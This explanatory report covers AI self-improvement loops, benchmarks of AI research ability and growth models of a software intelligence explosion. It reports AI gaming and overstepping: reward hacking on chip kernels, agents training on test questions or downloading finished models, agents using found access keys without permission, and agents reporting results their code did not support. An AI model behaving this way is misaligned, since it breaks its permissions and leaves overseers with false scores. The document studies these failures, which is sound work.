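A system from the start-up Weco AI applies the loop to the kind of agent that runs such experiments. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) describes a rewriting agent that edits the code of a research agent. The rewriting agent can change the research agent's prompts, what it remembers, how it chooses which solution to build on and which solution it submits. The models, the research agent's budget and the rule for accepting a rewrite stay fixed.

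The research agent has to improve code for three kinds of task: training machine-learning models, solving optimisation puzzles, and improving other agents' scaffolds. It sees one set of scores while it works, but the loop grades it on private data, which makes gaming harder. The fixed budget prevents an agent from winning by spending more.

In eight days the loop tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. Weco then compared the evolved agent with the original and with a research agent its staff had developed over two years. Only the first row shows tasks the loop used to select rewrites.

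| Test | Original agent | Evolved agent | Staff-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection tasks, private grade | 0.703 | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| Programming-contest optimisation (ALE-Bench) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| Machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| Research codebases (FML-Bench) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
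| Reward hacking on chip kernels (lower is better) | 55% | 32% | 39% |

The gains transfer even to weather forecasting, which the loop had never encountered, though that result comes from a single task and three runs. The research-codebase result is effectively a tie with the staff-built agent. In the last row, reward hacking means that a kernel looked faster in an isolated test but lost most of the speedup, or crashed, in real training. The loop never selected against reward hacking. The evolved agent explores several strategies at once and works from short summaries instead of its full history, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter. It also repaired a scoring script that crashed whenever one test case failed.

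The eight-day run did not test whether the gains compound, because the staff-built agent did all the rewriting. The research agent got better at research but had no part in improving itself. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test, with the research agent accepted at step 47 doing the rewriting. They compared it with the staff-built agent in three runs each, starting from the same code.

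The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the staff-built one. The evolved agent got near its final level in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the team called the result inconclusive because there were so few runs. The same version had matched or beaten the staff-built agent on all four outside benchmarks, so it was a better researcher, but the results did not show that it was better at making improvements.

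### What changes, and who does the improving

For forecasting, the size of these loops' gains matters less than which part of the AI system changes and whether the improved product does the next round of improving.

| System | What the loop changes | Does the product do the improving? |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scaffold | Yes, except for a fixed procedure |
| Hyperagents | Scaffold, including the modifier | Yes |
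| AlphaEvolve | Single components of training, chips and data centres | Only indirectly, through later Gemini models |
| Autoresearch | Training code of a small model | No |
| Weco's system | Scaffold of a research agent | Only in the ignition test |

Scaffolds are quick to change, so a loop can test dozens of them in a week. A faster training component helps every later model, but usually by only a few percent. Retraining the model can improve all its abilities, including its ability to propose further improvements, but none of the systems in the table retrains the model that proposes its changes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues left that for later work because of the computing it would require. In July 2026, the journalist Martin Schlak reported in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that no AI could yet create a complete, improved copy of itself.

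Changing its own weights would not be enough for a program to achieve recursive self-improvement. In 2017, programs became superhuman at Go and chess by playing against themselves, and every improvement gave them a stronger opponent to learn from. But the learning algorithm, which people had designed, stayed the same, and the programs became no better at designing game-playing programs.

### Why the gains flatten

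A scaffold mostly helps a model use the abilities it already has, by giving it better tools, more attempts and a check on its answers. Once the scaffold does this well, the remaining failures come from gaps in the model's knowledge or reasoning. The Weco run shows signs of this limit. The loop accepted five rewrites in its first 50 steps and two in the next 49. In the ignition test, running 50 more steps from the step-47 agent ended near 0.78, about where the original run had finished, regardless of which agent did the rewriting.

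Burtsev models progress within one research approach as a limited stock. In the reference case, the next gain is twice as hard to achieve when half the stock is gone and five times as hard when 80 percent is gone. If each unit of improvement initially leads to 2.5 more, and AI's contribution to research stays the same, that ratio falls to 1.25 at the halfway point and drops below 1 past 60 percent. Running the loop faster only uses up the stock sooner. A new approach can replenish it, which for a scaffold could mean a better underlying model. But a better model may make parts of the old scaffold unnecessary, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge.

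A fixed scoring rule also makes scores level off. An agent that already scores 93 percent can gain only seven more points, however much better it becomes. As real gains shrink, they also become hard to tell from luck. If 100 equally good agents each received a grade with a typical random error of 0.01, the luckiest would look about 0.025 better than it was. The loop would then build on an improvement that didn't exist. And when real gains are hard to find, exploiting a flaw in the test may be the easiest way to raise the score.

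Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents, so that the test gets harder as they improve. The new tasks must then be checked to make sure they are worth solving and the answers are right. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI before joining OpenAI, told Schlak that verification is "the real gap" on the way to autonomous systems. He also said that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve. A computer can check a chip kernel in seconds, but it may take months of training to find out whether a new research direction is valuable.

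## Which parts of AI research AI can do

A computer can score only part of the work in AI research. Researchers write code, run specified experiments, debug, propose experiments and choose problems. AI's skill at these tasks declines in roughly that order, as does the quality of the evidence of its skill.

### Writing code

Anthropic reports that models' scores on SWE-bench, the benchmark of real software projects that the Darwin Gödel Machine practised on, rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. The benchmark is therefore no longer useful for comparing good models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which leaves more room for improvement. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that the model completes half the time.

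*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its hundred or so tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 percent. Most tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Some come from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems used in 2024 to compare agents with human experts.

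| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Early 2025 | About 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR (2026) puts the doubling time at about 196 days over its whole record and about 131 days for models since 2023. The last value in the table dates from May 2026. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. Extrapolating the faster trend would put the best models at roughly 50 hours by December 2026.

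A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it. It is only a rough boundary between the tasks a model can do and those it can't. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so someone who already knew the code might need much less time. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the whole piece of work instead of running automatic checks.

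There is also evidence from messier work, though it comes from the company that makes the model. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76 percent of Anthropic employees' most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, as judged by another copy of Claude, up 50 percentage points in six months.

### Running a specified experiment

Reproducing a published result is the clearest example of research that AI can do, since someone else has already chosen the question and the method. In the CORE-Bench benchmark, a model receives a paper's code and data and has to confirm the findings. Anthropic reports that AI systems' scores on it rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

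Anthropic runs a harder test on every model it releases. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

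A 52-fold speedup leaves less than 2 percent of the original running time, so the starting code must have been very slow. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much the starting code could be improved, and warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. Production code leaves much less room for improvement, as AlphaEvolve's small saving on Gemini's training showed. The comparison between models is more reliable, because each started from the same code. The comparison with people covers only a working day, and Anthropic gives no figure for what an engineer could achieve in a month.

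OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September, includes a similar exercise. The agent gets one H100, an Nvidia chip common in AI training, and has to train a small language model to a target level as quickly as possible. Its score is the percentage by which it cuts the original training time. The best human solution cuts it by 72 percent, making training about 3.6 times as fast. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI cautions that success in such a small setup does not show that a model can design and operate a frontier-scale training run.

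### Reaching a goal without a method

Agents have more to decide in post-training. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small pretrained model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100. The agents had to find their own data and choose their own training method. They could not train on the test questions or submit a different model, and if an AI judge caught them cheating, they received the untrained model's score. The tasks covered all 28 combinations of four pretrained models and seven benchmarks.

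In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 percent. The untrained models averaged 7.5 percent, and the official versions that their developers had post-trained averaged 51.1 percent. The untrained models reached 18.1 percent when the prompt contained a few worked examples, so part of the agents' gain probably came from teaching the models how to format an answer.

Agents did beat the official versions of models on some narrow targets. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89 percent on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67 percent for Google's version. But the agent trained the model only for that test, while Google wanted a general-purpose model. The agents also had a disadvantage, because official post-training takes thousands of hours of chip time, more than they had.

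Agents had improved by November. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent:

| Target | Agent-trained | Official version |
|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 93.5% | 84.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.0% | 82.2% |
| Writing Python functions (HumanEval) | 56.1% | 70.1% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 30.5% | 33.3% |
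| Health advice (HealthBench) | 27.5% | 29.6% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 15.0% | 26.7% |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 13.6% | 49.2% |
| Weighted average | 36.5% | 44.8% |

On this model, the agent closed about 79 percent of the gap between the untrained and official versions. In March, the best agent had closed 36 percent across all four models. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but the change is too large to dismiss. However, each score in the agent's column comes from a different specialist model, while all the scores in the right-hand column come from a single official model.

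The agents' mistakes in March included some that a junior researcher might make. Rank and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 4.5, with less than ten hours left, started a training job that needed almost fifteen. The agent lost nearly six hours before the job timed out, then cut the dataset from about 200,000 examples to 20,000 and finished. Other agents cheated by training on test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. An automated laboratory would have to catch such behaviour reliably, because a high score from training on the test questions could be mistaken for a breakthrough.

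### Debugging

A bug can waste days of computing power or produce a believable but wrong result. OpenAI tests its models on 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours to days to resolve. The evaluation also includes six tasks in which the model must rediscover misbehaving models or faulty training environments without hints about what to look for.

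GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05 percent, or 32 of the 41. This was a meaningful improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol but below the level that OpenAI treats as indicating "High" self-improvement capability under its safety policy.

Humans score 100 percent on such a test because it includes only bugs that somebody had already fixed. Different people fixed different bugs, and perhaps no single researcher could have fixed them all, so Astra may well debug better than a typical staff member. But full automation means replacing the whole staff. A laboratory that relied on Astra alone would have left about nine of these bugs unfixed, at least on the first attempt, and some bugs invalidate every experiment that builds on the faulty one.

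Claude successfully debugged a failure at Anthropic in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two or three days Anthropic would normally expect. The crashes made it obvious that something was wrong, but researchers would have no reason to start looking for a bug that quietly makes a worthless idea look good.

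### Proposing experiments

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude-based agents designed every experiment themselves. The agents studied whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, which is a problem in AI safety. The project measured methods against two scores, the weak supervisor's own and the strong model's after training on correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 80 percent, a method that reached 70 would recover half the gap.

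Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, perhaps ten times as many hours as the humans worked. Their compute cost about $18,000, or around $22 an hour. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The winning method also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This transfer problem matters most for recursive self-improvement, since the point of small experiments is to learn what will work in large models.

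Anthropic also tested whether models could choose a better next step than its researchers. It searched the researchers' sessions with Claude from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Various models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

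The choice of cases favours the model, because the researcher's move had turned out badly in every one. Anthropic acknowledges this and ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's move had been strong, where the models won only about 20 percent of the time. If researchers make a strong move nine times out of ten, a model that wins 20 percent of those cases and 64 percent of the others would have the better idea about 24 percent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is still useful for comparing the two models, since both faced the same cases, but with 129 cases each figure has a margin of error of about eight points.

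*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models and people more directly. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but tests only the last two. The model under test acts as a "Researcher" that describes experiments in words. A separate coding model writes the code, runs it on one H100 and reports back. The coding model is the same in every run, which keeps programming skill out of the comparison. The benchmark has eight tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and pretraining language models, and the Researcher can use up to 40 hours of H100 time on each.

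Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts had the same limits and the same coding model, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. If the best expert attempt needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

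Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, while the experts' runs cost $9,123. For the best models at each point in time, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the quality of models' final results with the expert's, regardless of speed. Relative quality doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration. Progress flattens within a run, which could explain why this trend differs from the one for speed. If an expert spends the last 20 hours on small refinements, a model that works only slightly better may pass the expert's final score at hour 20 and receive a multiplier of 2. Near expert level, modest gains in quality can therefore look like large gains in speed. The saving in compute is real,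 but it does not mean that the discoveries are getting better at the same rate.

TasteVal also gives the Researcher a quick and accurate score for each attempt, which frontier research rarely offers. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the scores on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The model usually responded by building its own test set. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts in the baseline had been able to see their scores.

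The strongest human experts were better than AI at judging whether a result was real. They first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also seldom abandoned an idea halfway and tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually made one change at a time.

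Chan and colleagues describe a looser test of the same abilities, in which an automated pipeline came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. *Nature* published the research on the pipeline in March 2026. Workshops welcome early and modest results, so acceptance shows that a program can take a project from idea to presentable manuscript, but not that the idea was worth pursuing.

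### Choosing problems

People chose the problem in all these tests except the automated paper. Anthropic reports that Claude's judgement still has large gaps when it has to choose goals, in both engineering and research. Anthropic gives no score for this, and a good one would be hard to devise.

Predicting which research ideas will succeed is similar to choosing which ones to pursue. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems predicted this more accurately than human experts in some situations. But the systems judged ideas that had already been proposed, and an idea that works may still be unimportant. *rTaste* (2026) describes a more open-ended evaluation, in which agents start from a published paper and choose what to test. It also cites studies in which research agents reported results their own code did not support and judged poorly when they had enough evidence to stop.

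The research group Epoch AI tested AI models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, graded six recent models by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and none met it on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

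On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a problem for laboratories that want AI to review AI research, because the reviewing model may have the same faults as the model that did the research.

Epoch studies the AI industry and doesn't build frontier models, so its tasks are a sample of general research and analysis. They include little of the fast, measurable experimentation that the same models do well. This may explain much of the difference between Hong's results and TasteVal's, and it suggests that good benchmark results overstate how much of a research job a model can take over.

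### Whether research taste is a separate faculty

Anthropic says people have an advantage for now in research taste, which includes choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognizing dead ends. People have other advantages too, although some treat taste as the last one. They fixed bugs that Astra could not, and they still post-train better general-purpose models. Their advantage in taste also has limits, because on short problems with a clear score, Opus 5.5 already designs experiments more efficiently than the best of a small group of experts.

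Anthropic suggests that taste "might be just another AI capability" that models lack for a time and then acquire. It compares taste to explaining why a joke is funny or working out what another person believes, which also once seemed out of reach. The analogy shows only that people have confidently predicted such limits before and been wrong. TasteVal provides better evidence. Since December 2025 the compute multiplier has risen along with models' general capability, doubling with every 4.6 points on Epoch's index. Jaffe and Sherburn think this rise may have happened without AI companies training directly for experimental taste. Opus 5.0's multiplier also rose when it had more time to reason between experiments. These results suggest that taste is not wholly separate from general reasoning.

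The best objection is that models' research taste has improved only in choosing and adapting known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 final submissions by originality. Some followed a known recipe, some combined known components, and some changed a component substantially. None contained a component new to the literature, and a search through about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs found none either. If progress eventually requires new ideas, the present trend could slow.

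The human experts did not invent anything on these tasks either. Of their submissions, 20 percent followed a known recipe, 72 percent combined known parts and 8 percent modified a known part. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention, or the tasks may not reward it. The models' lack of new ideas therefore counts against any claim that AI can originate research directions, but it isn't evidence of a difference between models and people.

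Anthropic also replies that AI research rarely depends on sudden insight. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind all current frontier models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it. This describes much of the work fairly but understates the role of judgement. Experiments take most of a laboratory's research compute, and its researchers can think of far more incremental experiments than it can run. Deciding which ones deserve a large training run is a matter of taste, and a bad choice wastes a lot of compute.

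Whether training can teach that kind of judgement depends largely on feedback. Models have improved fastest on work that a program can mark, which includes designing experiments for a task with a score. Choosing a research programme produces one result after months or years, and that result also depends on luck, execution and available compute. Models have also improved slowly at predicting results, even for short experiments. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, they have closed about half the gap between a naive guess, which repeats the previous score, and the best prediction that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would not close 90 percent of the gap until late 2030.

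People learn research taste under the same conditions, from far fewer projects than an AI company has on record. Chan and colleagues point out that these companies have unmatched data on their own workflows. Each company records thousands of proposals, failed runs and abandoned directions, and a model could train on all of them. But the records cover what happened to the ideas people pursued and contain almost nothing about the ideas they turned down, so a model trained on them might learn to imitate the company's existing preferences.

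A fair test would have models and researchers choose problems independently, give each list the same resources and compare the results. TasteVal does this for experiments that take hours. Running the test on whole research problems would take a lot of compute and perhaps a year, and by then the company would have replaced the models being tested.

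## Diminishing returns to research

Even if AI eventually does all AI research, including choosing the problems, progress could speed up or slow down. Most analyses of an intelligence explosion use a model that economists built for human research to weigh the growing number of AIs doing research against the shrinking number of easy discoveries left.

### Ideas that get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) splits the growth of a technology into two factors, the number of researchers and their productivity. In the industries, products and firms it examined, research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply.

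Ideas got harder to find both in chipmaking and in the American economy as a whole, but much faster in the economy. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the research effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the density of chips doubled more than 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of density. For the whole economy, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) calculate from Bloom's data, in *Estimating Idea Production*, that research effort grew by 5.15 percent a year from 1948 to 2014, while productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) grew by 1.41 percent. Each doubling of effort there went with about a quarter of a doubling in productivity.

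### The growth model

The standard model goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

*A* is software quality, which in practice usually means algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is its rate of increase. *E* is effective research labour, the number of researchers adjusted for how much each gets done. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, E^λ ÷ A^β, which is easier to interpret.

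The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. Economists usually expect a lower value, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some tasks have to wait for others. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 62 percent.

The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder as efficiency improves. If the workforce stays the same size, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the last when β is 1, and the same amount of time when β is 0.

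To keep growth steady, the workforce has to grow enough to offset the using up of easy ideas. The ratio λ/β is *r*, the returns to research effort, or the number of doublings of *A* that each doubling of *E* can sustain. For software to keep doubling at a steady pace, the workforce must quadruple with each doubling if *r* is 0.5, but grow by only 41 percent if *r* is 2.

### When AI supplies the labour

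In a fully automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, the extra labour comes from better software. If inference becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. *E* is then proportional to *A*, so the workforce doubles whenever software efficiency doubles. A doubling of the workforce is more than steady growth requires if *r* is above 1, and less if *r* is below 1.

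The algebra gives the same answer. When *E* is proportional to *A*, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if *r* is above 1. In this model, the elasticity that determines whether acceleration sustains itself is 1 − β + λ, which exceeds 1 under the same condition.

This works neatly only for inference efficiency, because more efficient training improves the researchers rather than adding more of them. Keeping the same equation requires assuming that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the workforce, an assumption Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable.

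Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Whether progress speeds up from there depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

| Doubling | Researchers at work | Papers needed (fading) | Time | Papers needed (accelerating) | Time |
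|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

Ideas get harder to find in both versions. In the fading version, the required number of papers triples each time the workforce doubles, so *r* is about 0.63. In the accelerating version, the required number grows by half with each doubling, so *r* is about 1.7.

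Until AI can do all the research, it adds less labour than these equations assume. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate for today's partial automation, using Epoch AI's index of benchmark results to measure capability. Progress would accelerate on its own if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. The productivity gains that engineers report suggest about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, though the figure has been rising.

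### The size of an automated workforce

Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers a company could run by dividing the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) its chips can generate in a day by the number a day of research requires. OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. Models produced 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Dividing ten trillion by 500,000 gives an estimate of 20 million AI researchers.

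The estimate allows for an error of about a factor of ten in either direction. The workforce is equivalent to 2 million researchers if a day's research takes 5 million tokens, and 200 million if it takes 50,000. Both figures are far above the thousands that frontier companies employ.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, which estimated about 7 million in October 2025. Epoch compared the tokens AI processes with the tokens a person effectively processes while reading, thinking and writing. These digital workers could do only the tasks that AI could already do.

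Chan and colleagues' figure assumes that the company devotes all of its inference compute to the AI workforce. If it kept 90 percent for customers, the workforce would be a tenth as large. The figure also assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would need about as much compute to run as today's models, but such an AI might need far more at first. In one case Forethought considers, AI has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, so ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

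That handicap might not last long. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of running a model at a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, though cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall. Even at the slowest rate, a fixed budget would pay for a hundred times as many automated researchers after about two years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold.

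### How fast progress would accelerate

In Chan and colleagues' main example, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, the averages of estimates for three fields of AI. The growth rate of software quality, A, is then proportional to A^0.39, so each doubling of A makes progress 31 percent faster, and the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. They start from an estimate that software improvements alone currently double training efficiency every 4.5 months. The second doubling takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the fourth 2.0. After eight or nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as today.

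The 17-month figure depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. The first row of the table below is Chan and colleagues' case. The other rows apply their formula to smaller exponents that give the same *r*.

| λ | β | *r* | Each doubling takes | Tenfold speed after | Software improvement by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% as long as the last | 17 months | About 370-fold |
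| 1.00 | 0.721 | 1.39 | 82% | 23 months | Almost 4,000-fold |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 87% | 32 months | About 130,000-fold |

An *r* above 1 means that progress would accelerate, but gives little indication of how sharply. The last column may matter more than the delay. Every row assumes that *r* stays constant, although it must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches the limits of what a fixed stock of chips can do. A 370-fold improvement would bring software much less close to those limits than a 130,000-fold one.

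Nobody knows how much AI can improve before it reaches a limit. Forethought sees no reason to think the limit is just above the level of the first fully automated researchers, since people are probably not the most intelligent beings possible. Training those systems will probably take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests that training could become far more efficient.

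The λ of 1.40 in the first row is also a problem. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6, as if they helped one another more than they got in one another's way. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of many earlier studies that instead found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, call an exponent above 1 unrealistic, even though one appears in their own line of work.

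They blame the data, which are too poor to separate the two exponents, and hope that the ratio is more reliable. If the number of researchers and the efficiency of software both grow at steady rates, only the ratio of those rates can be learned from the data, and all three rows of the table would fit equally well. Erdil and colleagues found that research effort and productivity rose so closely together in Bloom's figures for the American economy that 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for telling λ from β. The history of AI research may therefore be enough to tell whether progress would accelerate, but not whether tenfold speed would take one and a half years or almost three.

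The example also leaves out what happens when the automated workforce arrives. Chan and colleagues expect millions of AI researchers but start at today's pace, which thousands of human researchers produce. If the workforce suddenly became a thousand times larger, the first doubling would shrink from 4.5 months to 12 minutes with a λ of 1.40, or to about a day with a λ of 0.70. Neither is believable, because a single experiment can take longer than a day. Ho and Whitfill note that the model puts no hard limit on how much research can happen at once. Forethought suggests a much smaller jump, from a doubling every six months to one every month or two, but describes this as speculation.

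### Estimates of *r*

Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* for several kinds of software. For four of them, they had only an average rate of improvement over several years, such as one doubling every nine months in computer vision from 2012 to 2022. They measured research labour by counting the distinct authors who published on each subject. They started with a very wide range of possible values for *r* and calculated how far this evidence narrowed it.

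They had much better data for chess, with more than 250 measurements of the program Stockfish. The table also includes their estimate for the American economy.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 3.54 | 90% range 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 | 90% range 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 90% range 0.82 to 2.42 |
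| Linear programming | 1.08 | 90% range 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Stockfish | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| American economy | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06, if more research speeds up growth |

The highest estimate, for SAT solvers, has a weak basis. Erdil and colleagues derived the solvers' rate of improvement by combining the usual two-year doubling for chips with a statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

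Stockfish is the only case where the data separate the two exponents reasonably well. The estimates are 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, both far below the values in Chan and colleagues' example. With those exponents, each doubling would take about 6 percent longer than the last, so progress would slow gradually. Research effort here means the number of test games the project ran each day, not the number of people working on it. The result is therefore better evidence about the returns to experiments than about the returns to labour.

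Stockfish also shows that a simple calculation of *r* can be misleading. Dividing the annual growth in its efficiency (55 percent) by the annual growth in the number of tests (23 percent) gives an *r* of 2.4, almost three times the more careful estimate. The figure of about five for Moore's law comes from the same kind of division and deserves the same caution.

Ho and Whitfill also applied the method to language models and updated the estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning. Their central values of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models. The 90 percent interval for language models, 1.069 to 3.212, just excludes 1. The value 1 is well within the intervals for computer vision (0.727 to 2.094) and reinforcement learning (0.380 to 2.708). These intervals are calculated assuming that the growth model and the author counts are correct, so the uncertainty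 is greater than they indicate.

They also measured research effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while the training efficiency of language models improved threefold. If compute accounts for two thirds of research effort and labour for the rest, *r* is about 0.96, compared with well above 1 for language models when effort is measured by counting papers.

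### Sources of bias

Using author counts to measure research labour could make the estimate of *r* too high or too low. In computer vision, an *r* of about 1.45 and a doubling of efficiency every nine months imply that the number of authors doubled roughly every 13 months. The value of *r* would be 2 if the labour that drove progress actually doubled every 18 months, and 1 if it doubled every nine months.

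Much of that labour may come from outside the field. For instance, language models use "residual connections", which pass information around layers of a network and owe a lot to work in computer vision. Leaving out such contributions biases *r* only if they grew at a different rate from the labour that is counted. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research grew more slowly than research at AI companies. If so, including it would reduce the measured growth in effort and raise their company-based estimate of *r*. But a definition that included all of computer vision would be too broad, because most papers in that field do nothing for language models.

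A more serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period. Researchers could run more and larger experiments every year, and some of their algorithms help only at large scale. Counting only authors attributes all of the resulting progress to them. This makes *r* too high for predicting progress on a fixed stock of chips, and may also explain why the estimate of λ is above 1.

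Ho and Whitfill estimate how large the correction might be. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, and counting its research costs more broadly raises compute's share to about 75 percent. They use two thirds as a central figure for that share and assume that each input contributes to research in proportion to its share of spending. If compute stays fixed, doubling the labour then raises total research effort by only 26 percent, and every estimate of *r* falls by a factor of three. The central values drop from 1.2 to 1.9 down to 0.4 to 0.6, and even the top of the interval for language models falls to 1.07.

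The correction could be smaller if AI researchers learned more from each experiment or if better algorithms reduced the compute each experiment needs, and larger if labour is a poor substitute for compute.

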